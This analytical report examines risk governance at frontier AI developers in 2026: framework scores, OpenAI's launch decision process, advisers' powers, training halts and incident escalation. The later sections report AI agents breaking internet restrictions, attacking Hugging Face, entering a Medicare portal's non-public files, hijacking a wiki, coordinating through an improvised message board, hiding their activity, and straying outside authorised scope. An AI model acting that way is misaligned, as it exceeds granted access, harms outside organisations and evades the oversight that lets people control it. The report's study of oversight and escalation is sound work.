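The governance ceiling may depend on companies outside the frontier, which may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. The paper doesn't check how much the ceiling depends on these companies, but the published scores make that possible. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score comes only from companies outside the leading group of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and eight of those 16 criteria concern governance. Including only those five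 developers lowers the governance ceiling from 75% to about 62%. The leading developers could still improve a lot by copying only one another, since Anthropic scores 49% on governance, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%.

The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates. This conflict of interest is a concern because G42 alone sets the ceiling for management risk committees and external audit. Without G42, the governance ceiling is about 70%, so the conflict doesn't explain the gap.

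The view that developers mainly need to adopt existing practices is weaker for the independent checks. No company scores above 50% on challenge to management, a central risk function or internal audit, so a developer would have to look outside the industry for a good model. It could copy a bank's structure fairly easily, but an internal auditor at an AI company also needs to know how to test whether a model's safeguards hold. Methods for that are still immature, so internal audit needs some innovation as well.

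The innovation label doesn't fit all of risk analysis either. A company could meet three of its criteria, which together make up a fifth of its weight, without any new science. Two cover how the company sets its risk tolerance, including whether it consults the public or regulators, and the third covers whether it has a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. Yet only Google DeepMind scores above 0% on either risk tolerance criterion, with 10% on one of them, and the best score for the halting policy is 50%.

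Differences in the criteria may also explain part of the gap between the ceilings. A company can get a high governance score by describing a committee clearly. One risk analysis criterion is far more demanding, because the company must justify its claim that its thresholds and safeguards keep risk below its tolerance. The governance ceiling would probably be lower if its criteria required proof that the committee had ever changed a decision.

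The view that developers have adopted risk governance is well supported for officers, committees and reporting lines, but less so for audit and challenge. It is still unclear whether chief executives want a risk officer who can delay a launch.

### How far can the scores be trusted?

A company may do more or less than it writes in its public framework. Amazon and Meta score 0% on internal audit because their frameworks don't mention any role for audit in managing AI risk, although Schuett saw signs of internal audit at big technology companies. A new version of Google DeepMind's framework replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". The company's score for an advisory committee then fell from 90% in the July 2025 ratings to 10% in the later study, but the councils may well have kept meeting.

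The scores can also overstate a company's risk governance, because a company may write an excellent framework and ignore it. They measure whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, so a promise of external audit earns credit even if the company then hires an auditor without enough expertise or independence. For the same reason, nobody has shown that a company that scores 49% is safer than one that scores 20%.

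Scoring also involves judgement, and the two editions of the ratings show roughly how much. Ten of the 40 governance scores for Anthropic and OpenAI changed between editions, each by about 25 points, although Stelling and colleagues report that only Google DeepMind and xAI updated their frameworks during the analysis. OpenAI's score for external audit, for example, fell from 75% to 50%. The researchers say they reviewed other companies' scores for consistency whenever one company changed its framework, which may explain some of the changes. The changes mostly cancelled out, so Anthropic's governance total went from 48% to 49% and OpenAI's from 38% to 35%. The totals are steadier than the individual scores, but the differences of a few points between xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind still mean very little.

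The choice of benchmark matters more, because Campos, Papadatos and Murray helped write both the risk management scheme and the study that scores companies against it. The study therefore measures how closely companies match SaferAI's idea of good governance. Some of the weights are debatable. A governing body outside the board counts for 10% of the governance score, as much as internal audit and three times as much as an executive risk officer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of the company from outside, supplies 7.5 of Anthropic's 49 points. A company without such a body would lose 10 points even if its board committee were flawless, though many well-run companies in other industries don't have one.

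The benchmark also suits some documents better than others. METR notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains rather than focusing solely on catastrophes. This may partly explain Cohere's low score of 7%, but the effect can't be large, because NVIDIA scores 23%, slightly above the median.

Several of the scores are out of date. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.0 replaced it on February 24, 2026, and added sections on risk reports and their external review. Google DeepMind and Meta published new versions of their frameworks in April.

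### The frameworks in mid-2026

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers most of these changes, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no framework of their own, and each received a D− or an F.

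These grades cover four indicators, of which risk governance is one. Each expert weighed the indicators as they saw fit, and the index gives no separate governance grade. The reviewers also credited Google DeepMind's approach to security, which may be why it ranks third here but last of the five on SaferAI's governance score.

The index isn't fully independent confirmation either. The Institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and drew on its evidence, though it left the grading to its own panel. When the panel complains about missing auditors and unclear authority, it is partly looking where SaferAI told it to look. (According to the Institute, SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026.)

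The evidence behind the grades shows real changes since the earlier study. Meta's framework of April 7, 2026 puts the Chief AI Officer in charge of the whole evaluation and mitigation process and makes a Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for carrying it out. Meta also lets employees report breaches anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. SaferAI gave Microsoft 75% for similar protections, and the same score would add 2.5 points to Meta's old governance total. The new framework still describes no internal or external audit. It gives the board oversight of compliance but specifies no power over model releases.

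Google DeepMind's April 17, 2026 version made less progress on governance. The company states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but the Institute found no named decision-maker, no dedicated risk officer and no audit function.

The reviewers found no defined decision-making authority at xAI and no advisory, audit or oversight body. They called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". However, they relied on xAI's August 2025 framework rather than its December 2025 one, so their findings may not describe xAI's current arrangements.

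OpenAI was still using its April 2025 framework. The reviewers objected that OpenAI's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the Institute recommended removing that power. The Institute also urged Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority, because outsiders could not tell which internal body, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

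## Who decides whether a model goes ahead, and who can object?

OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision on every model. An internal committee gives advice but cannot stop a release. Most other developers have published less about who decides.

### A go/no-go decision, step by step

OpenAI has published enough for outsiders to follow a decision from start to finish. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In August 2026 the company announced that it would revise the framework, but it was still using the existing thresholds on September 3, when it released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The procedure has six steps:

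1. OpenAI decides whether the framework covers the model. It covers every frontier model meant for outside release, and also internal agents that substantially advance the state of the art. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, settles unclear cases.
2. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. For each test, OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
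3. The advisory group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is too thin, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.
4. Staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the residual risk, and any gaps in the information.
5. The advisory group recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes stronger ones or a more limited release.
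6. The chief executive or the designee accepts or rejects the recommendation. Whoever approves a release also accepts the residual risk.

The framework doesn't assign the two reports to a particular team. This matters because whoever drafts a report chooses which results to put on the first page.

OpenAI promises to keep a record of the reports and the advisory group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* for complying with new laws in California and the European Union, while keeping its older framework as the foundation. Under the new framework, the company also writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold.

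#### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) summarises the kind of evidence that goes into the two reports. As evidence of capability, it reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In assessments led by human experts, it also broke into a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

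Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

These improvements are large, but they aren't enough to decide whether to release the model. If each trick worked independently 8.5% of the time and there were no other safeguards, an attacker who tried ten would succeed at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). There are other safeguards, including classifiers meant to detect misuse, so someone has to judge how much they catch. The honeypot result also depends on the number of tests, which OpenAI did not give in its announcement. Even with no attempts in 100 tests, the true rate could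 plausibly be as high as 3%.

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It did not say who reached that conclusion or what the advisory group had recommended.

### Why the risk owner shouldn't also be the challenger

Launch deadlines are one reason to separate the two roles. Another is that someone who has spent six months building a safeguard will tend to trust it, even when trying to be fair. And if the same person owns the risk and challenges the decision, any disagreement stays in that person's private thoughts, leaving no record for a director or an auditor.

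Separating the roles has drawbacks. A challenger usually knows less about the system than the people who built it, and loses little by objecting because they aren't responsible for launching it. These are good reasons to leave the decision with someone accountable for both delay and harm, but they don't justify removing the challenger.

OpenAI's framework doesn't name an owner for each risk, but the chief executive or a designee is in effect the owner because they accept the residual risk. The advisory group looks more like a second line, but it has two roles. It oversees how OpenAI designs and carries out the framework, together with the head of the safety organisation, and then judges whether the resulting safeguards are good enough. The framework doesn't prohibit members of the group from reviewing their own teams' work.

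OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate, so a chief executive could wait for a difficult chair to be replaced.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is also hard to place in the three lines model. If a launch needs the officer's approval, the officer shares responsibility for it and belongs at least partly to the first line. If the officer's signature only confirms that they reviewed the evidence and raised any objections, the officer belongs to the second line but has less power.

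### What the other developers have published

Most other developers name a person or body but give little detail about its powers. Apart from Anthropic's officer, Stelling and colleagues found only brief mentions of a related role, at G42, Cohere and Microsoft. The table gives a framework's date or version where the evidence applies to a specific one.

| Developer | Role or body | Part in the decision | What is unclear |
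|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Advises the chief executive, who decides | Whether leadership has ever overruled it |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Responsible Scaling Officer | Acts as executive risk officer | Whether the officer is in the first or second line |
| G42 (as scored in 2025) | Frontier AI Governance Board | Serves as a management risk committee | How it relates to the executive role that G42 mentions |
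| Google DeepMind (2025 and April 2026) | "Appropriate governance function" | Not specified | Which body, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement |
| Meta (April 2026) | Chief AI Officer, and Director of Alignment and Risk | The officer is in charge of evaluation and mitigation, and the director carries them out | Who challenges them independently |
| Microsoft (as scored in 2025) | Risk owners | Answer for particular risks | Whether anyone does the full job of an executive risk officer |
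| xAI (August 2025) | None that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could find | Not specified | Whether the December 2025 version changed this |

Meta and Microsoft each name a person, which makes it easier to know whom to hold responsible. That isn't enough, because someone who runs the process or owns the risk is in the first line. Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, no longer names its internal councils, so an employee who wanted to object to a launch couldn't learn from the public text whom to approach.

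### Four powers an adviser can hold

If an adviser thinks a launch is unsafe and the chief executive disagrees, the adviser may only have the right to be consulted, or may also be able to demand written reasons, delay the launch or veto it.

#### Consultation

A right to be consulted adds little work or delay, and it leaves one person clearly responsible for the result. But the chief executive can disregard the advice without having to tell anyone else.

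OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) isn't guaranteed a part in launch decisions. It normally reviews every covered launch, but leadership can also decide "without the SAG's participation". The framework explains that the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by dragging out the debate.

It is reasonable to stop a group from holding up a launch by never answering, but the present clause also allows leadership to bypass a group that is ready to answer. OpenAI could instead set a deadline, after which leadership could go ahead and the record would show that the group didn't respond.

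#### Written reasons

An adviser who can demand written reasons makes the chief executive put claims in writing that others can check later. OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 shows why this is useful. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the company had a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When an agent did reach the internet, OpenAI could identify a gap in the argument and had a specific reason to stop.

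An executive who is about to accept a risk of severe harm should probably have to write a page explaining why, since doing so takes little effort. Written reasons don't stop a bad launch, though, and a company can write a plausible reason for almost anything. Lawyers who expect the memo to turn up in court may also remove whatever was informative. The *Frontier Governance Framework* comes close to requiring such an explanation, since the advisory group's recommendations inform the written justification, but it doesn't require leadership to answer the group's objections.

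#### Delay

A power to delay is most useful when the two sides disagree about facts that more testing could settle. In the earlier invented case, the model had a 27% chance of being over its threshold. Suppose that two more weeks of tests would reveal the problem half of the time if it existed, and that the company would then fix it. If *H* is the harm from releasing a model that is over the threshold and *D* is the cost of the delay, waiting is worthwhile when

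0.27 × 0.5 × *H* > *D*,

or when the harm is more than about 7.4 times the cost of the delay. If the extra tests could reveal nothing, waiting for them would only cost money. A delay is therefore worth as much as the tests that fit into it, and Anthropic's long biology trial, which ended without a clear answer, suggests that this is sometimes not much.

Advisers could also abuse the power to delay a launch. Someone who can do so repeatedly has a veto in practice, which OpenAI's clause is meant to prevent. A fixed limit would help, such as one two-week delay per launch, after which the dispute goes to the board.

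OpenAI already gives some staff the power to pause training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a rule that sends the most serious monitoring alerts to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The people who want to continue therefore have to show that it is safe. This makes sense for a training run, which a company can usually restart, but the rule would be much harder to apply to a launch with a public date.

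#### Veto

If a chief executive has heard the objections, read the evidence and still wants to launch, only a veto can stop the launch. The Future of Life Institute proposes removing the OpenAI leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, which would in effect give the group a veto. The main argument for this is the incentive problem from the invented case, in which most of the harm from a bad launch falls on people outside the company.

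There are also good arguments against letting advisers block a launch. An adviser with that power shares responsibility for the launch and loses some of the independence that made the advice valuable. The adviser may also be too cautious, because people will blame them for a disaster but rarely notice the benefits they missed while a model was delayed for six months. And a group that knows its decision is final may hesitate to raise doubts that it would have raised freely as an adviser.

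A chief executive who lost the override could still fill the group with agreeable members, so the recommendation would change little unless someone else, such as a board committee, controlled appointments and removals.

For most launches, written reasons and a limited delay followed by referral to the board would provide much of the benefit of a veto with fewer of its problems. The case for a veto is stronger at the Critical level. There, OpenAI's rule is to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, so leadership has supposedly already given up trading safety for speed. Someone must still judge whether the safeguards meet the standard, and OpenAI set up the advisory group to make that kind of judgement. The group should be able to block a launch but not order one.

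### The halts of 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its own work several times in 2026. An early case involved internal use, which needs a go/no-go decision as much as a public release does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The framework requires a review, but not a pause, when safeguards don't work as expected, so OpenAI seems to have gone further than it had to.

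#### August: Astra and the two-week training pause

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra on August 7, after concluding the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. By August 18, some Astra training and testing met the new security controls, while many other workloads were still paused.

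It is unclear whether this partial halt satisfied the framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the framework as a commitment to pause development at the Critical threshold. The framework's own wording commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework gives detailed examples only for the High level, and OpenAI wrote in it that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical.

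On a strict reading, all development of Astra should have stopped until that standard existed. OpenAI could reply that its new controls were the standard, and that it had only failed to rule out the Critical level before confirming it on September 1. The framework doesn't require the company to publish the standard, so outsiders can't tell which reading is right.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 18 it linked this pause to its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face and to the early results on Astra. In its September post, OpenAI said it paused after the attack to secure the training systems. Condon (2026) dates the company's first halt to July in an Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. If that was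 the same pause, the Critical rule can't have triggered it, because the worrying results on Astra came in only a few days before August 7.

OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the hold on August 18, and OpenAI restarted the run on August 28 after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The company did not say who had judged that the run met those requirements.

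The clearest explanation from a named person came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). This suggests a broad judgement by leadership rather than a threshold that triggered the decision automatically, though it doesn't establish who made the decision.

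#### September: a failed assumption

The September pause was wider. After the agent got around its internet restrictions on September 20, OpenAI stopped that training run and decided never to resume training that model. It later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further.

Condon reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI's own report gives the failed restriction as the reason, but given the timing, public pressure may also have played a part.

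The framework arguably required this pause for any model at the Critical level, because such models need sufficient safeguards during development and OpenAI had just learned that one of its safeguards didn't work. For less capable models, the pause would have been voluntary. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards, but it didn't say who had to be confident.

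#### A shelved release and a second company

OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The framework would not automatically forbid such a release. For a model at the High or Critical level, OpenAI must show that it has addressed the ways a misaligned model could cause severe harm. It can do so by showing that the model follows instructions, that monitoring would catch misbehaviour, or that the model lacks the access to do damage. Someone therefore had to judge whether the other protections could make up for the model's behaviour.

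Anthropic at first took a different position from OpenAI, saying in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, as Axios noted. But by the end of the month it had disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. The two statements are compatible, since a company can pause some training environments without stopping work on its best models.

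#### What the halts reveal about the override

These halts are evidence that executives with the final say sometimes use it to stop. They are much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI leadership's power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group is harmless, because the company's posts on Astra from August 7 to September 1 don't mention the group. The public record would look the same if the group had asked for a two-month pause and leadership had cut it to two weeks. OpenAI could fix this by publishing the group's recommendation, even in a sentence, whenever it announces a halt or a restart.

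The same gap appears in proposals for the whole industry to pause together. The Future of Life Institute points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have conditionally supported such a pause without specifying what would trigger it, what would end it or who would adjudicate.

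## How should warnings reach people who can act on them?

A warning should go to a named person with the authority to stop the work, and it should arrive by a fixed deadline. This went wrong in two incidents at OpenAI in 2026. After one of its agents got into an Australian government portal, the company took weeks to notice and several more weeks to tell the government. In the other incident, staff saw signs of trouble well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but nobody stopped the tests.

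### The parts of an escalation procedure

A working procedure has six parts, and each one prevents a different failure.

- The trigger is the event that obliges someone to report. Without a clear trigger, people can know about a problem and honestly believe that they needn't pass it on. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki site. Officials at the company knew but chose not to disclose it, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, and OpenAI later explained that the episode didn't amount to a security incident.
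- The recipient is a named person, with a deputy for nights and holidays. A warning sent to a shared inbox is nobody's job in particular.
- The deadline limits how long people may check a warning before they pass it on. Without one, investigators can always justify another day of checking.
- Interim authority allows someone to halt the work before anyone has settled the facts. Without it, a model keeps running while managers find out whether it is dangerous.
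- A second route leads around the recipient, in case the recipient caused the problem or ignores the warning. Without it, one person can bury a report.
- The duty to answer obliges the recipient to tell the reporter what they decided and why. Without it, the reporter can't tell whether silence means that someone fixed the problem or that nobody read the message, and may not bother next time.

A procedure can have most of these parts and still fail. For example, a strict deadline for warning an officer doesn't help if the officer can't halt anything.

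### Routine reports, emergencies and staff concerns

Routine risk reports go to senior management and the board on a fixed schedule. They cover the level of each risk, overdue safeguards and near misses. They are too slow for an emergency, but they can reveal links between events that looked harmless separately. If one team sees an agent misbehave in May and another team does in June, each may consider its own incident minor. A central risk function that receives both reports may notice a pattern.

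Warnings about urgent incidents need a route that skips layers of management. NVIDIA's framework includes safety drills, in which staff rehearse responding to an emergency. A drill can reveal that a phone number is out of date, or that the engineer on call doesn't think they are allowed to stop a training run. Few other provisions in the frameworks test whether a procedure works before the company needs it.

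Staff need a way to raise concerns outside the chain of command, because a concern may be about their own manager. Anthropic's anonymous channel allows complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to go to the board, but it only covers breaches of the company's policy. In the invented case of the model that scored 57%, the launch team followed the framework as written, so an engineer who thought the launch was reckless would have had no breach to report. A channel for safety concerns should also accept complaints that the rules themselves are inadequate.

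### The Medicare portal: slow detection, then slow escalation

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model was researching government spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. It had trouble finding the figures and gained access to non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records, according to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*.

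Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a fairly exact timeline, in Australian Eastern Standard Time, based on emails that the Australian government later tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent accesses the portal's non-public files | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
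| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15, 6 p.m. | The agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

The usual figure for the delay is 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That count runs from June 18 in California to September 10 in Australia. Measured in a single time zone, the delay was 83 days.

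Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI noticed the Medicare case. It began looking through earlier training and testing only after the Hugging Face incident in July, and the review spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Without that incident, OpenAI might never have found the case. Better monitoring might have shortened this stage, but an escalation procedure could not have, because nobody at OpenAI had yet noticed anything to escalate.

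Slow escalation accounted for the remaining delay of at least 29 days. OpenAI attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, because an agency that receives a string of false alarms from a company will start to take its emails less seriously. The same review flagged activity on three other Australian sites, and on one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, the material OpenAI's agents downloaded appears to have been public already.

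But the extra time did not make the notice accurate. OpenAI's email to Services Australia reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI's public statement from late September, which Gibson reproduces, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A short notice on August 12 that marked which points were uncertain would have served the agency better than a late one that was wrong. Services Australia took the portal offline within six days of receiving the email. At the same speed, it would have responded to an August 12 notice by about August 18, four weeks earlier than it did. Somebody else could have found the same weakness during those four weeks.

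OpenAI's choice of recipient wasted less time but caused about as much anger. The company sent its report to an inbox that staff checked once a day and that also attracted hoaxes. Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, said that incident reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was none of these, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to Australian lawmakers on October 6 and conceded that the company should have responded better (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*).

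The Australian side also had an escalation problem. Services Australia rated the incident as low impact, and nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the first notice to the prime minister's office. The agency's security chief did not contact the AI Safety Institute until a minister's adviser asked about it. He had put checking and fixing the portal first, which is defensible for a technical team, but it shows why agencies should have a list of people to notify before an incident, when nobody is busy with repairs.

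### Hugging Face: staff saw the signs but let the tests run

By contrast, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's staff noticed parts of the problem early but failed to respond adequately.

In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents going online when they weren't allowed to. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the message board. According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), the on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI's technical report on the incident also lists an outage that the agents caused in an internal system in early July.

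The intrusion at Hugging Face began on July 11, two weeks after the alert, and lasted until July 13. Hugging Face contained it and published a post on July 16 blaming "an autonomous AI agent system". Two anonymous sources told Reuters that OpenAI realised the agent was its own only after that post (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). The two companies first spoke about the attack on or around July 20, and OpenAI told the public on July 21. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

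So the victim's warning seems to be the one that reached the people in charge. Even then, OpenAI did not immediately stop everything. On July 19, three days after Hugging Face's post, agents in OpenAI's tests got into the company's internal systems.

Several people at OpenAI realised some of what its agents were doing, but apparently nobody combined what they knew. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* therefore oversimplifies when it describes two months in which the agents hacked through systems "without anyone realizing what the agents were doing". It is unclear whether the on-call staff in June knew what another team had seen in May. If they did, their judgement was poor. Otherwise, the company lacked a place where someone would have seen both observations together, and better judgement on the night might not have helped.

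The June decision is the most instructive part of the case. The on-call staff seem to have had a trigger, an alert and the authority to stop the test, which is more than many escalation procedures provide. But they had no rule for what to do when unsure. OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule for serious alerts addresses this by making a pause the default. The company has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also plans to centralise its incident response, which should make it easier to connect one team's observations with another's.

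Slow detection also contributed. The technical report concludes that the guardrails in OpenAI's public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI had switched some safeguards off for these tests to measure the models' full abilities. Switching off the safeguards that restrain a model is sensible for this purpose, but the monitoring that shows staff what the model is doing can stay on.

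The evidence on this case is still incomplete. OpenAI set the terms for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, who looked only at the week of the attack, so the account of May and June comes mostly from OpenAI's own report.

### Deadlines for the easier cases

On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which defines misalignment as behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. This broad definition is a better trigger than "security incident" was, and it would probably have covered the German wiki episode. Any employee may flag a case. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

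OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those that affect outsiders, have no fixed timetable, although Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible". The Hugging Face attack would have been treated as a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

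The order is reasonable because a complex case takes longer to understand and early publicity can expose a victim. But these deadlines are for telling the public. The victim needs to know much sooner, and a private message doesn't have to wait for a full explanation. The framework would be stronger with a separate deadline, perhaps 24 or 48 hours, for privately contacting any organisation that a model may have harmed. OpenAI sent its Medicare email six days before it published the framework, but the six reports published with the framework did not include the case.

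### Legal deadlines start when the company knows

Three sets of rules give developers deadlines for reporting incidents to authorities.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident |
| The same law, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
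| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | A state office | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The Code asks for a first report by the deadline and fuller ones later, which is roughly what Services Australia needed in August.

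These deadlines start when the developer knows about the incident, so none of them limits how long detection can take. If the California deadline had applied to the Medicare case, it would have run out around August 27, two weeks before OpenAI's email, but it would not have counted the 54 days before August 12. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI went public at most five days after it realised what had happened, which would count as prompt under most of these rules, although its staff had seen warning signs since May. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a small reason not to look too hard for incidents.

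California's law probably didn't cover the Medicare case. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, theft of or tampering with model weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they lead to death or injury. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit the deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face agents tried to hide what they were doing, so it is arguable whether the fourth kind covers their case. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, told The Indian Express that reporting such incidents was still voluntary and that Congress should make it mandatory.

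Australia may go further. On November 10 its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review prompted by the Medicare case. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to report rogue models immediately. But according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review only asks officials to consider reporting deadlines, and it creates no duty and sets no start date.

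### Why people keep quiet

All of these procedures depend on someone deciding to speak up. In a speak-up culture, staff report problems early, including problems they aren't sure about. Whether a company has such a culture depends more on how it has treated people who raised false alarms than on whether it tells staff to speak up.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a chance *p* that something is wrong. If they report it and are right, they gain *g* in credit. If they are wrong, they lose *r* in reputation and goodwill. Someone who looked only at their own interest would report when *pg* > (1 − *p*)*r*, which means when

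*p* > *r* / (*r* + *g*).

If the penalty for a false alarm is four times the reward for a correct one, the engineer will stay silent until they are 80% sure, but if it is only a quarter of the reward, they will speak at 20%. Most people also care about the harm itself, which lowers these thresholds, but a larger penalty still raises them. Early signs of trouble are nearly always weak, so a company that punishes false alarms will mostly hear about problems that are already obvious. Thanking people for reports that turn out to be false alarms is an easy way to lower *r*.

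Managers face the same incentives when they decide what to pass upward, and they also have a launch date to meet. Staff also notice how leaders handle bad news. Employees who knew that officials had kept the wiki episode private could reasonably have concluded that the company didn't much want to hear about another such episode.

#### Legal protection for whistleblowers

The law can reduce *r* by forbidding retaliation. In California, SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. An engineer outside the safety teams who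 finds a problem may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers more people but mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

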